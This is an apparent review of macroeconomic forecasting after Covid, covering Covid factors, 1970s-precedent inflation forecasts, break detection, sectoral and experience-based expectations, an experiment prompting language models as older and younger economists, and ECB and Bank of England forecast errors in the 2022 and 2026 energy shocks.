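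The old factors alone fit the pandemic months poorly. In a normal recession people cut spending on durable goods more than on services, but in 2020 spending on restaurants, travel and health care collapsed, while spending on furniture and recreational goods soon rose sharply. Adding a Covid factor explained most of this. The factor accounted for more than 60 percent of the variation across series that the old factors left unexplained from March to July 2020, less than 10 percent from 2022, and essentially none in 2023. The shocks behind it closely followed the waves of Covid deaths, although the model contained no health data.

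An earlier paper, *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021), explains why a standard VAR has trouble with the pandemic months. A VAR with n variables can identify at most n kinds of shock, and the pandemic added another. If the model omits this shock, it attributes the effects to ordinary shocks, so a few months distort the coefficients. In that paper, unemployment returned to normal about a year after a Covid shock, while the effects of an ordinary unemployment shock lasted longer.

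Stock and Watson then tested whether the responses in Λ had changed after the pandemic, using data from March 2023 onwards. At the 5 percent level, the test rejected stability for 5 of the 128 series, compared with about 6 expected by chance. With only 19 months of new data, the test would miss many moderate changes. Shocks also seemed to spread through the economy over time much as before, except that the factor linked to consumer spending had become less persistent.

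For forecasts of output and employment, this is a good reason to keep the pre-2020 relationships. Starting a new sample in 2020 would throw away fifty years of data that still seem to apply and leave a short sample dominated by the months that fit worst. Forecasters can add a Covid factor, reduce the weight of the extreme months, or both. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) estimates a Covid factor for 2020 and 2021 and also adapts Lenza and Primiceri's scaling to quarterly data.

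The case is much weaker for inflation, because none of the 128 series is a price. Gertler (2025), in *Comments on "Recovery from Covid" by James Stock and Mark Watson*, called the inflation surge another distinctive feature of the recovery and suggested a follow-up model that includes it. The old treatments are hard to extend to the surge because much of it came after June 2021, when the Covid factor was already small. Cascaldi-Garcia's dummies end in August 2020, so that model treats the high inflation of 2021 and 2022 as ordinary data.

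## Reconstructed forecasts of the inflation surge that began in 2021

In February 2021, the median professional forecaster expected American consumer prices to rise by 2.5 percent that year, and the Congressional Budget Office expected 1.9 percent. Annualized monthly inflation then averaged 6.93 percent. Economists have since used the data available at the time to test whether another model or sample would have done better. Because they know what happened next, they can easily find a method that would have worked, so their reasons for choosing a method matter as much as its accuracy.

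Stevanović thinks the surge had enough in common with an earlier period for data from that period to help forecast it. He cites his work with Moran and Surprenant, which found that a special Covid factor explains nothing about inflation in 2021–23 beyond what ordinary shocks, notably loose monetary policy, explain. If the causes were familiar, an earlier episode with similar causes could serve as a guide, and he chose the oil shocks of the 1970s.

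### One model with different weights on the 1970s

All of Stevanović's main forecasts start from December 2020 and cover the next 12 months without using any new data. His baseline is the autoregression with one extra term for the previous month's shock, estimated on data from 1960 to 2020. He then adjusts it in several ways.

The simplest adjustment was to estimate the same model only on data from 1973–1980. Another was an intercept correction. He estimated the model on data through January 1978, forecast the next 12 months and recorded the error in each forecast. He then added the first month's error to the forecast for January 2021, the second month's to the forecast for February, and so on. This raised the forecast by an average of 3.3 points. A more cautious version averaged the errors from 96 starting dates between 1973 and 1980.

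The last adjustment weights every past month by how closely its oil price growth z(t) resembled that of December 2020, z(T):

w(t) ∝ exp{ −[z(t) − z(T)]² / (2b²) }

Stevanović chose b by cross-validation, which gave about 23 percentage points. A month whose oil price growth differed from December 2020's by 23 points gets 61 percent of the full weight, and one that differed by 70 points gets 1 percent. This weighting reduces the sample from 732 months to an effective size of about 33.

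The table compares these forecasts with forecasts from three kinds of model that were supposed to adapt automatically. The last column is derived from his monthly forecasts.

| Method | Average forecast for 2021 (percent) | Root mean squared error, month by month (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full sample, 1960–2020 | 3.52 | 4.3 |
| Same model, 1973–1980 only | 6.19 | 2.4 |
| Intercept correction from 1978–79 | 6.83 | 3.3 |
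| Intercept correction averaged over 1973–1980 | 5.00 | 3.2 |
| Weights based on oil prices | 7.82 | 2.4 |
| Markov-switching model | 3.29 | 4.6 |
| Time-varying-parameter model | 1.73 | 6.0 |
| Average of five machine-learning models | 3.00 | 4.9 |

The intercept correction came within 0.1 points of the outcome for the year, but much of that was luck. A forecast of 6.93 percent for every month would have had a monthly error of 2.7 points, compared with 3.3 for the intercept correction, which copies the random monthly ups and downs of 1978. The intercept correction predicted 8.3 percent for August, when inflation was 3.4, and 4.7 percent for October, when inflation was 11.5. Stevanović argues that policymakers needed to know whether inflation would be high over 2021 as a whole. That is fair, but all the adjusted forecasts predicted that it would be, so his argument gives no reason to prefer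 a forecast of 6.83 percent to one of 6.19.

The adaptive models failed for different reasons. A Markov-switching model switches between a low-inflation and a high-inflation regime, but it needs data from the new regime before it assigns a switch much probability. In December 2020 it assigned almost no probability to the high-inflation regime. The time-varying model's parameters had adjusted to the price falls of 2020. The machine-learning models, which ranged from penalized regressions to a neural network, used about 128 American series and still forecast lower inflation than the baseline did.

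The full-sample forecast failed even though the sample included the 1970s. The years 1973–1980 supply 96 of its 732 months, or 13 percent, so the estimated average stays close to that of the other 87 percent. Keeping the old data in case of another oil shock would have helped a forecaster very little. Starting the sample in 1985 would have removed even that small benefit, so the usual debate over the start date made little difference in 2021. Giving the 1970s all the weight raised the forecast from 3.5 to 6.2 percent.

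New data didn't quickly close the gap between forecast and actual inflation. Stevanović re-estimated the models every month from January to September 2021 and forecast inflation for the rest of the year. The baseline model never predicted more than about 5 percent. From May, the machine-learning models raised their forecasts for the next month or two, but they kept predicting a quick return to the old rates. The oil-weighted forecasts started high and then fluctuated, because oil price growth changes sharply from month to month.

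However, a forecaster who kept using the 1970s model would have predicted inflation of about 8 percent for 2023, when the rate was 4.1 percent, because the model's coefficients imply a long-run average of 8.3 percent. That error is larger than the full-sample model's error in 2021. The oil-weighted coefficients imply an even higher long-run average, 14 percent. Both models describe a period when high inflation lasted for years, unlike the spikes before 1955, which mostly faded within two or three years.

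### Choosing the right precedent

Stevanović chose the 1970s by judgement and argues that a forecaster could have made the same choice in December 2020. Oil prices were recovering fast, fiscal and monetary policy were very loose, and the New York Fed's index of supply-chain pressure was, by his figures, 4 standard deviations above its average. But the New York Fed only introduced that index in January 2022. The shipping costs and delivery times behind it were available earlier, though nobody had yet combined them into an index showing such unusual pressure. He also chose 1978–79 for the intercept correction because it resembled early 2021, which a forecaster in December 2020 could not have seen.

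In his favour, he did make a forecast based on the 1970s in May 2021, and it was far above any other available at the time. By then, annualised monthly inflation had already passed 6 percent.

The choice of the 1970s over other precedents is also debatable. Stevanović rejects the Korean War because that spike was brief and came from demand. Yet he cites Giannone and Primiceri's finding that demand was the main cause of the surge after the pandemic. In his own simulation, removing the demand shocks of 2021 lowers peak inflation by about 2.5 points. He concludes that a precedent based on supply shocks was, if anything, too cautious. But if demand mattered that much, the Korean War becomes a more plausible precedent, and it would have suggested a rapid fall in inflation after the rise.

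To check that his result did not depend on a lucky choice of window, Stevanović tried every combination of eight starting years (1970–1977) and seven final years (1978–1984). Of these 56 windows, 34 gave forecasts between 5.5 and 8.5 percent. This is reassuring about the exact dates, but it doesn't test the choice of decade, since all 56 windows include 1977 and 1978. Windows that start in 1970 or end in 1984 give lower forecasts, closer to 5 percent, and the 1977–1980 window gives 9.3 percent.

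The forecast also depends on the software. The 1973–1980 window gives 6.19 percent in one program and 7.69 percent in another because they search for the best coefficients differently. Estimating the long-run average from only 96 months makes the forecast sensitive to this difference. The 1.5-point gap is more than half the improvement over the full sample, though Stevanović calls the differences slight.

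The intercept correction depends even more on the precedent. Starting dates from September 1977 to April 1979 give forecasts of 6 to 8 percent for 2021. Starting dates in 1974 and 1975 give negative forecasts, because the model of the time overpredicted inflation as it fell after the first oil shock. A forecaster therefore had to know that 2021 would resemble the part of the 1970s when inflation was rising. Averaging over all the starting dates avoids this choice but closes less than half of the gap.

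The oil-price weights were meant to reduce the need for judgement. They worked for headline inflation but not for core inflation, which averaged 5.3 percent in 2021. The oil-weighted and full-sample models both predicted 2.2 percent, while the model estimated on 1973–1980 predicted 5.3 percent. Across eight other price indexes, from consumer spending to raw materials, the 1973–1980 model came closest for five, the oil-weighted model for two, the intercept correction for one, and the full-sample and adaptive models for none. Stevanović also lists the oil-weighted model as closest for nonferrous metals, but in his own figures the intercept correction came closer.

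The only other episode he tests is the surge of 1979, with the first oil shock as the precedent and December 1978 as the forecast origin.

| Method | Average forecast for 1979 (percent) |
|---|---|
| Data from 1960 to 1978 | 8.0 |
| Same model, 1973–1975 only | 9.1 |
| Intercept correction from 1973 | 12.9 |
| Weights based on oil prices | 7.7 |
| *Outcome* | *12.5* |

The intercept correction again came closest, and the other two methods helped little or not at all. The oil-weighted model did worse than the unadjusted one because oil prices were not yet rising fast at the end of 1978.

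Both tests cover years in which inflation surged, so they don't measure how often the method would have raised a false alarm in years like 2008, when oil prices rose steeply and inflation then collapsed. Suppose a forecaster expects inflation of 6.2 percent if 1970s conditions return and 3.5 percent otherwise. Forecasting 6.2 percent instead of 3.5 lowers the expected squared error only if a return is more likely than not. If the chance is one in four, the best forecast is 4.2 percent. That would have been a sensible forecast in December 2020, but it would have been 2.7 points too low.

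### Detecting the change as it happened

A forecaster who did not want to rely on a precedent could have watched for a break instead, but standard tests are poor at detecting recent breaks. They usually exclude break dates in the first and last 15 percent of the sample, so a test on monthly data from 1960 to 2020 cannot place a break later than 2011.

Hall, Tavlas and colleagues (2025), in *On the detection of structural breaks*, argue that a forecaster in 2020 knew a huge shock had just hit the economy, which these tests do not take into account. They test for a break around the date of the shock and repeat the test as each new observation arrives. In their simulations, this method would have identified a break in inflation by the end of 2020, well before the Federal Reserve or the European Central Bank recognised one.

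This seems to contradict Stevanović, who holds that no test could have detected the change in December 2020 because it had not happened yet. The two accounts may describe different changes. American inflation was unusually low for much of 2020, so any break detected by December would have been in data that pointed to lower inflation. Stevanović's time-varying model shows the danger of forecasting from such a break. He took its design from other work by Hall, Tavlas and Wang and built in the assumption that a break had probably occurred in January 2020, which is the kind of prior knowledge the test relies on. The model produced the worst forecast of all. An early warning could still have given a central bank a reason to trust its usual model less, but it would not have provided a better forecast.

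A third approach is to wait for the first bad forecasts and learn as much as possible from them. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, model the logarithm of the price level as a straight-line trend, which implies constant inflation. If prices are 0.5 percent above the forecast, the error could have several causes, each implying a different later path for prices. The table shows how far prices should then be above the old trend for each cause.

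| Cause of the error | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off outlier | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step up in the price level | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New trend that gradually flattens | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| New straight trend | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

The flattening trend adds ψ × ln(k+1) in month k after the break, so a single error of 0.5 in the first month is enough to estimate ψ as 0.5/ln 2, or about 0.72. Identifying which row is right takes at least one more month's figure, and one is often enough. In simulations, a change in the trend's growth rate four times the size of a typical shock showed up after one observation more than 90 percent of the time, and a change twice the size of a typical shock showed up after two. When nothing had changed, the false alarm rate stayed near the chosen 1 percent.

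Castle and colleagues applied the method to British consumer prices from March 2021 to March 2024, using data starting in 2010. After any two consecutive large errors of the same sign, they tested which kind of new trend best explained the errors and forecast from that trend. They found several breaks, and one set of forecasts stayed accurate for 16 months, through the inflation peak of over 9 percent and into the slowdown. For the last break, in October 2023, the estimate from the first error almost exactly matched the final estimate.

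The method needs no data from the 1970s or even the 1990s, which is a strong argument against the idea that only an old precedent could have helped. But it can't predict a surge, only adjust the forecast after one has started. Part of its success also comes from assuming a trend that flattens like a logarithm, which implies that the extra inflation will fade, as it did in Britain. In the 1970s, the same assumption would have repeatedly forecast a slowdown that took years to arrive. Castle and colleagues acknowledge that a correction based on one error makes the forecast worse if that error was an outlier, and that the forecast holds only until the next break.

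*Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* (2026), written partly in response to the Bernanke review of the Bank's forecasting, reports substantial gains over the Bank's own projections. It attributes some of the Bank's errors to unpredictable shocks and others to slow reactions.

### More flexible models, or more series

Models with drifting coefficients are supposed to adjust to a change without anyone having to identify it. Over two decades, economists proposed many refinements to these models and tested most of them before 2020. Lusompa and Sattiraju, of the Kansas City Fed, found that the refinements did not improve on the basic version's inflation forecasts during the pandemic. They suggested that forecasters might need new variables or a new class of models.

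Adding new variables seems more promising. Watson (2026), in *Forecasting the Covid Surge in Inflation*, used only current and past inflation data, in models with stochastic volatility and changing persistence. The models of a single inflation series did no better in real time than the forecasters who had treated the 2021 shocks as temporary, but models that also used inflation in separate sectors did better.

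A single series can hide the difference between a broad rise in prices and a narrow one. Suppose inflation rises by 4 points. Every price in the economy may be rising 4 points faster, or one category that makes up 5 percent of spending may be rising 80 points faster while the rest stay the same. The overall figure is identical, and a single-series model has to treat both cases alike. A sectoral model can split inflation in each sector i into four parts:

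inflation(i,t) = common trend(t) + own trend(i,t) + common noise(t) + own noise(i,t)

The model attributes most of a jump in a single sector's inflation to that sector's noise or trend, but it raises its estimate of the common trend when inflation rises in many sectors together and stays up.

Liberty Street Economics (2022), the New York Fed's research blog, published estimates from a model like this with 17 categories of consumer spending. In these estimates, the large swings of 2020 were mostly temporary and often limited to particular sectors, but at some point in the fall of 2021 a persistent trend largely common to all sectors became dominant. This helps explain Watson's result. Sectoral data probably could not have helped forecasters predict the surge in December 2020, when Stevanović's forecasts start, but by late 2021 forecasters could have used them to see that it was no longer limited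 to a few goods in short supply. The largest errors Watson set out to explain came in late 2021 and 2022.

Sectoral data also avoid the main weakness of Stevanović's approach, which is that someone has to choose a precedent. The panels of cities and industries used to estimate the Phillips curve have the same advantage.

Other recent data may have held an earlier signal. Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-$\pi^*$*, used a neural network to link trend inflation to 122 American indicators, with data from 1970. In the trend-and-noise model, only surprises in inflation itself can move the estimated trend. Here the trend follows

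trend(t) = q × trend(t−1) + (1−q) × f[x(t)]

where x(t) contains the indicators, f is the function that the network estimates, and q sets how slowly the trend moves. The trend can therefore rise before inflation does. One version chooses f to give the best forecasts for the following year.

Montes-Galdón re-estimated the model every month from December 2020 to November 2023. In early 2021, the forward-looking version predicted inflation of nearly 4 percent over the next year, mainly because of employment and the growth of money and credit. Professional forecasters expected 2.2 percent, and the outcome was 7.3 percent. Even with plenty of data and the ability to use it in complicated ways, the model predicted less than half of the rise. Over the whole surge, it was more accurate than the trend-and-noise model and a forecast of no change, but only about as accurate as an autoregression, and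 the professional forecasters anticipated the fall in inflation earlier.

### Memories of the 1970s

Some American households came closer than the professionals. In February 2021, respondents over 60 in the New York Fed's consumer survey expected inflation of 4.0 percent over the next year, while those under 40 expected 3.0 percent. By the middle of the year, the older group expected nearly 6 percent and the younger group less than 5. The gap between them was about half a percentage point before the pandemic, peaked at almost 2 points, and had nearly disappeared by 2024. Stevanović sees the same mechanism at work as in his models, since the older respondents' experience, like a longer data sample, included the 1970s.

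He draws on a theory that people forecast from the inflation they have lived through. In *Learning from Inflation Experiences* (Malmendier and Nagel, 2016), each person estimates an autoregression and revises it every quarter, by an amount that depends on age. If the person only had to learn the average B, the rule would be

B(t) = B(t−1) + (θ / age in quarters) × [y(t) − B(t−1)]

People again adjust their expectations each quarter to close part of the gap between expected and actual inflation, but the fraction they close shrinks as they get older. When the parameter θ is 1, every quarter of a person's life counts equally, and a larger θ gives recent quarters more weight. With θ = 3, a 30-year-old closes 2.5 percent of the gap each quarter and a 70-year-old closes 1.1 percent.

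Malmendier and Nagel tested the rule on 57 years of answers to the Michigan consumer survey. They compared people of different ages at the same date, so an event that affected everyone equally could not explain the differences. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, people under 40 expected inflation several points higher than people over 60 did. The younger group had lived with high inflation for much of their lives, while the older group also remembered the calm 1950s and 1960s. An earlier draft, Malmendier and Nagel (2012), showed that the average forecast across ages behaves much like one that closes 1.8 percent of the gap each quarter. That is an effective sample of about 27 years by the measure used for exponential discounting.

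The rule explains 2021 less well than Stevanović suggests. By the end of 2020, the years 1973–1980 had only about 2 percent of the total weight if weights decline by 1.8 percent a quarter, and about 5 percent for a 70-year-old with θ = 3. They had 13 percent in the full-sample model that failed. Volatile years count for more in estimates of persistence than in estimates of an average, but lifetime averaging alone can hardly have made older people's forecasts much more responsive to a return of the 1970s than that model's forecasts were.

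The rule also implies that younger people revise their forecasts more after a surprise, but in early 2021 the older group revised faster. Perhaps older people believed that inflation is more persistent, so each high reading raised their forecasts more. The news may also have reminded them of the oil shocks. Stevanović cites work by Salle, Gorodnichenko and Coibion in which people who recalled past bouts of inflation expected more inflation, and even a simulated experience in a laboratory changed people's beliefs. Such recall is closer to his method of picking a similar episode than to averaging over a lifetime.

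Older respondents also expected higher inflation than younger ones before the pandemic, and a group that always expects higher inflation will seem accurate whenever inflation rises. Experience can also mislead people. Nagel's *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences* links experience-based expectations in the United States, Germany, Britain and Japan to long-lasting movements in real interest rates, which come with persistent errors in interest rate forecasts.

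Experience influences professionals too. Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2017), in *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, calculated the inflation forecast that each member of the Federal Reserve's policy committee since 1951 would make from lifetime experience alone. These forecasts helped to predict the members' votes, the tone of their speeches and the differences between their inflation projections. This doesn't show that experience made their projections more accurate, so it doesn't follow that an older committee would have forecast inflation in 2021 better.

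### Language models in the role of older and younger economists

No survey sorts professional forecasters by age as the household survey does, so Stevanović used language models as a substitute. He asked Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o to forecast monthly inflation for 2021 as an economist who had worked since the early 1970s, as one who had started in the mid-2000s, or with no biography. He did this with the data available in January, April, July and October 2021. All prompts for a given date contained the same data and stated that the model had no knowledge of later events. He ran each combination of model, biography and date five times, which produced 120 forecasts.

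The "older economist" always predicted more inflation than the "younger" one, and forecasts made without a biography fell in between. The last column of the table, calculated from his figures, spreads the gap over only the months still to be forecast.

| Inflation data through | Older economist, average for 2021 | Younger economist, average for 2021 | Gap | Gap over the remaining months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
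| December 2020 | 3.87 | 2.42 | 1.45 | 1.5 |
| March 2021 | 5.33 | 3.63 | 1.70 | 2.3 |
| September 2021 | 6.08 | 5.70 | 0.38 | 1.5 |

Stevanović notes that the older economist's January forecast matched the Survey of Professional Forecasters figure of 3.89 percent. But the survey figure is an average of four surveys taken during 2021. The February survey's forecast was 2.48 percent, almost exactly the same as the younger economist's. Even the older economist's January forecast was 3 percentage points below the outcome.

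Leakage is a problem here because both models were trained on text about the inflation of 2021, and telling them to forget it may not work. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) designed tests for this kind of hindsight and for distortions caused by the context in a prompt. None of the modern language models they examined passed.

Stevanović therefore makes no claim about the level of the forecasts and relies on the gap. If leakage raises both forecasts by the same amount L, then

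(older + L) − (younger + L) = older − younger

and L drops out. This requires the leakage to be the same for both biographies, which is doubtful. The older economist's biography mentions the oil embargo and the stagflation of the 1970s, and many articles that mention them were written in 2021 and 2022 about the new surge. Those words may bring out more of what the model knows about 2021.

He replies that the gap between the two forecasts shrank from 1.70 to 0.38 points as data came in, which fits the learning rule and would be hard to explain by leakage. But most of that narrowing occurred because nine of the year's twelve months were already known by October and were therefore the same in both forecasts. The two economists still disagreed by 1.5 points over the remaining three months, as much as they had in January.

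The prompts also largely determine the result. They tell the younger economist to start by assuming that inflation will stay as low and steady as it had been for twenty years. A model that follows this instruction will forecast low inflation whether or not experience affects real economists, so the experiment adds little to the household survey as evidence about memory. Repeating the experiment on the rise in American inflation in the spring of 2026, which came after both models had finished training, would remove the leakage, but the biographies would also need to leave out the assumption about future inflation.

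## Central bank forecasts in the energy shocks of 2022 and 2026

Central banks publish forecasts on fixed dates, so nobody can adjust them later to fit the outcome. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of England faced two jumps in energy prices with models built largely on years of low inflation. Prices jumped in 2021–22, before and after Russia invaded Ukraine, and again in 2026, when war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade.

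### The errors of 2021–23

The table compares some of the forecasts the two banks published with the inflation that followed. The ECB figures are annual averages, and the Bank of England's are for the last quarter of the year.

| Forecast | Period | Forecast (percent) | Outcome (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB, December 2020 | 2021 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| ECB, December 2021 | 2022 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| ECB, December 2021 | 2023 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
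| ECB, December 2022 | 2023 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Bank of England, November 2021 | End of 2022 | 3.4 | 10.8 |
| Bank of England, November 2022 | End of 2023 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

Both banks greatly underestimated inflation as it rose and overestimated it by about one percentage point as it fell. In November 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at about 5 percent the following April, but it peaked at 11.1 percent in October 2022.

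Some of these errors came from wrong assumptions about energy prices rather than from how the models were estimated. ECB staff assume that energy prices will follow the futures market instead of forecasting them. In 2022 they attributed about three quarters of their recent inflation errors to wrong assumptions, above all about energy prices. According to the ECB's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026), energy prices explained about 60 percent of short-term errors in 2025 and 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026, although energy makes up less than 10 percent of the consumer price basket.

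To see how much a better sample could have helped, suppose staff assume that energy prices will rise by z0 percent and the model uses a pass-through of b. Energy prices actually rise by z percent and the true pass-through is b*. The forecast error is then

b* × z − b × z0 = b × (z − z0) + (b* − b) × z

The first term comes from the assumption about energy prices and the second from the model. If staff assume no change in energy prices but prices rise by 40 percent, and b is 0.10 and b* is 0.15, the total error is 6 percentage points. The energy assumption accounts for 4 of those points, which no choice of estimation window could have removed. The other 2 come from the pass-through estimate, which depends on the data used.

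Ciccarelli and Kornprobst (2026) report in *Still fit for purpose* that the ECB's models still predicted too little inflation when ECB economists reran the projections with the actual paths of commodity prices, interest rates and exchange rates. Firms had passed on higher costs more aggressively than in the past, and wages had caught up with prices unusually fast. Ciccarelli and Kornprobst blame the models' equations, which were estimated largely on data from a period of low inflation.

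The size of this second error is hard to measure. The ECB compares its models with an "apparent" pass-through for 2022–24, which is the amount by which consumer prices exceeded a 2 percent trend divided by the amount by which energy prices exceeded their early 2020 level. That calculation attributes all the extra inflation to energy, including any that came from supply bottlenecks or government spending, so it probably overstates the models' error.

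The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His report of April 2024 found that the Bank's forecasts had become less accurate, but that other central banks and private forecasters had done about as badly. He was much more critical of the Bank's tools. Important software was out of date, and COMPASS, the main model, had significant shortcomings that staff worked around with makeshift fixes and a lot of judgement. He also worried that staff were making small changes to the previous forecast instead of asking whether the economy had changed.

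Bernanke recommended replacing COMPASS or thoroughly overhauling it. Among other things, he wanted models of wages and prices that allow inflation to become persistent, and closer study of how different groups form their expectations. Re-estimating the old equations on more data would not have provided either. In his comparison with other forecasters, those with quite different models and samples missed the surge too, which is a reason to be cautious about blaming COMPASS's short sample for the Bank's errors.

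### Why pass-through rises with inflation

Changing a price takes effort and may annoy customers, so many firms wait when costs rise a little. When costs and competitors' prices are rising fast, waiting becomes expensive. *The awakening of inflation and the return of the Phillips curve* (Neri, Conflitti and Lin, 2026), a Bank of Italy study, used the Bai–Perron test to date the changes in the euro area. Inflation rates in the table are monthly and annualised. The repricing data start in 2010 and exclude energy.

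| Measure | First regime | Second regime | Surge | After the surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation (percent) | 2.3 | 1.3 | 10.7 | 2.4 |
| Core inflation (percent) | 1.6 | 1.1 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Share of prices changed each month (percent) | 8.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 8.6 |

If every price is equally likely to change, firms revise 39 percent of prices within six months of a shock at a monthly rate of 7.8 percent, and 53 percent at a rate of 11.9 percent. The average size of price increases hardly changed, so prices rose faster because firms raised them more often.

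These regimes are a problem for forecasters who use only post-break data. The surge regime lasted 13 months for headline inflation and 18 for core, which was too short for a forecaster to estimate much from it before it ended. Average headline inflation afterwards was almost exactly the same as before 2008, and about a percentage point higher than in 2008–21. Data from before 2008 are therefore more useful for estimating the current average than any data in between, even though there have been three breaks since.

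Attention works in the same direction as repricing. Households and firms mostly ignore low inflation, but once they notice inflation, they adjust their expectations and wage claims faster. *Energy shocks and inflation* (Banerjee, De Fiore and colleagues, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, uses data from 27 economies to estimate how core inflation responds within a year to an oil supply disruption. The response was more than twice as large when inflation expectations were above target, though the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. Tight labour markets also seemed to increase pass-through, but that difference was not significant.

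A linear model has a single pass-through rate and therefore can't represent this. Suppose that each 1 percent rise in energy prices adds 0.04 percent to other prices when inflation is low and 0.12 percent when it is high. The sample contains 80 low-inflation quarters and 20 high-inflation ones. If energy shocks are equally large in both, least squares gives the average:

(80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.12) / 100 = 0.056

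The next table shows what happens when energy prices rise by 20 percent. The true effect on other prices is an increase of 0.8 percent when inflation is low and 2.4 percent when it is high. In the last row, the energy shocks in the high-inflation quarters are three times as large, so each of those quarters has nine times the weight.

| Data used to estimate the linear model | Estimated pass-through | Predicted effect | Error at low inflation | Error at high inflation |
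|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-inflation quarters only | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 too low |
| All quarters, equal shocks | 0.056 | 1.1 | 0.3 too high | 1.3 too low |
| All quarters, larger shocks at high inflation | 0.095 | 1.9 | 1.1 too high | 0.5 too low |

Adding the high-inflation quarters moves the error from one state to the other without removing it. A model in which pass-through depends on the inflation rate can be right in both:

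core(t) = a + [b0 + b1 × z(t−1)] × energy(t)

Here core(t) is core inflation, energy(t) is the rise in energy prices, and z(t−1) is the inflation rate before the shock. Only quarters with high inflation contain much information about b1, so a forecaster who uses this kind of model has a strong reason to keep the turbulent years in the sample. The euro area has had one such episode since 1999. The ECB has estimated such a model on nine member countries from 2002 to 2025, but inflation surged in all nine at the same time, so the panel adds less information than its size suggests.

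In an example from such a model, Ciccarelli and Kornprobst report that a 10 percent rise in energy and food prices raises core prices by 0.12 to 0.22 percent, depending on the state of the economy, compared with 0.09 percent in the linear version. The linear figure is below the whole range, so it isn't an average of the states shown. The gap is proportionally large but is at most 0.13 percentage points, so it would matter much to a forecaster only after very large rises in energy and food prices.

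### A steeper Phillips curve, for a while

More frequent repricing should also make inflation respond more strongly to slack. In the standard model of sticky prices, if a share f of prices changes each period and firms don't discount the future, the slope of the Phillips curve is proportional to f² / (1−f). Raising f from 7.8 to 11.9 percent multiplies the slope by about 2.4.

Neri and colleagues estimated the slope of the Phillips curve for the euro area in 1999–2008, 2009–2021 and 2022–2025. They used three versions of the equation, with and without past inflation and energy prices, and three measures of the gap between unemployment and its trend. In every version, the slope was modest in the first period, flatter in the second and much steeper in the third. Smith and colleagues found a large flattening in their European panel, but their data ended in 2021, before the curve steepened.

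The post-2021 estimates would show a steep Phillips curve even if unemployment had nothing to do with the rise in inflation, because inflation rose enormously while the unemployment gap stayed close to zero. Neri and colleagues think supply shocks dominated. They have better evidence for a steeper curve from the effects of monetary policy across member countries. When energy inflation was high, an unexpected tightening reduced inflation by more and raised unemployment by less, as a steeper curve implies.

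They also describe the steepening as temporary. By mid-2023 the share of prices changing each month was back near its level of the early 2010s. A forecaster who re-estimated the curve on data from 2022 onwards would have found a steep slope just as the reason for it was disappearing.

### The shock of 2026

The war in Iran began on 28 February 2026. According to Banerjee and colleagues, oil prices rose more than 120 percent from their pre-war low, compared with 77 percent after the invasion of Ukraine and about 180 percent after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. By early August, prices had fallen back towards their pre-war level.

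The 2022 energy shock was an obvious precedent for judging how far the 2026 shock would spread to other prices. Arce, Battistini and colleagues (2026), writing at the ECB in June, argued in *A tale of two energy crises* that the euro area was in a very different position from 2022.

| Starting conditions | Early 2022 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 5 to 6 percent and rising | Slightly below 2 percent |
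| New orders | Clearly growing | Roughly flat |
| Main limit on firms' production | Shortages of materials and equipment | Weak demand |
| Job vacancies | Near record highs | Back to pre-pandemic levels |
| Monetary and fiscal policy | Very supportive | Broadly neutral |
| Energy prices most affected | Gas and electricity | Oil and refined products |

On every line except the last, the 2022 conditions are the ones that tend to raise pass-through. The last line concerns the link between gas and electricity prices. Wholesale electricity prices followed gas prices closely in 2021–22, but by 2026 Europe generated more of its power from renewables and electricity prices reacted much less to gas. A model that used data from the 2022 crisis to estimate this link would already have been out of date.

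*Analytical perspectives on energy supply shocks* (Lane, 2026), by the ECB's chief economist, examines a difference that has the opposite implication, which is whether a shock hits energy supplies to the European Union alone or to the whole world. In its model of four regions linked by trade, both shocks raise European energy prices by 10 percent. Over three years, the energy component adds about 0.2 percentage points to inflation after either shock, but the other components add 0.4 points after the regional shock and 1.5 after the global one. After a regional shock, Europeans can switch to imports from places where energy is still cheap, but after a global shock those imports also become more expensive.

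The 2022 shock was closer to the regional case and the 2026 shock to the global one. If the model is right, a given rise in energy prices would add almost three times as much to inflation in 2026 as in 2022, whatever the starting conditions. Lane calls the results a worst case in some respects, because firms in the model can hardly replace oil and gas. But ECB staff do expect more expensive imports. They project that the export prices of the euro area's competitors will rise by 7.0 percent in 2026, which is 5.4 points more than they projected in December 2025 (slides for Lane (2026), in *Outlook for the euro area economy*).

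Lane also reported estimates for output from two sample lengths. A VAR estimated on data from 1985 to 2023 implies that a war-related disruption raising the oil price by 10 percent lowers euro area growth by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points in each of the next three years. Starting the sample in 2003 gives somewhat smaller effects, especially on consumption, probably because the euro area now uses much less oil per unit of output. The older data overstate the current effect, but a forecaster could correct for this by scaling the oil shock by oil use in each period, while keeping the extra eighteen years of data.

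### Two views of 2022 as a guide

Arce and colleagues mainly argue that the economy of 2026 was less likely to amplify an energy shock than that of 2022. But they also list several reasons why pass-through could be stronger than the starting conditions suggest: governments had less room to cap energy prices, oil prices reach consumers faster than gas prices do, and households and firms had just lived through high inflation.

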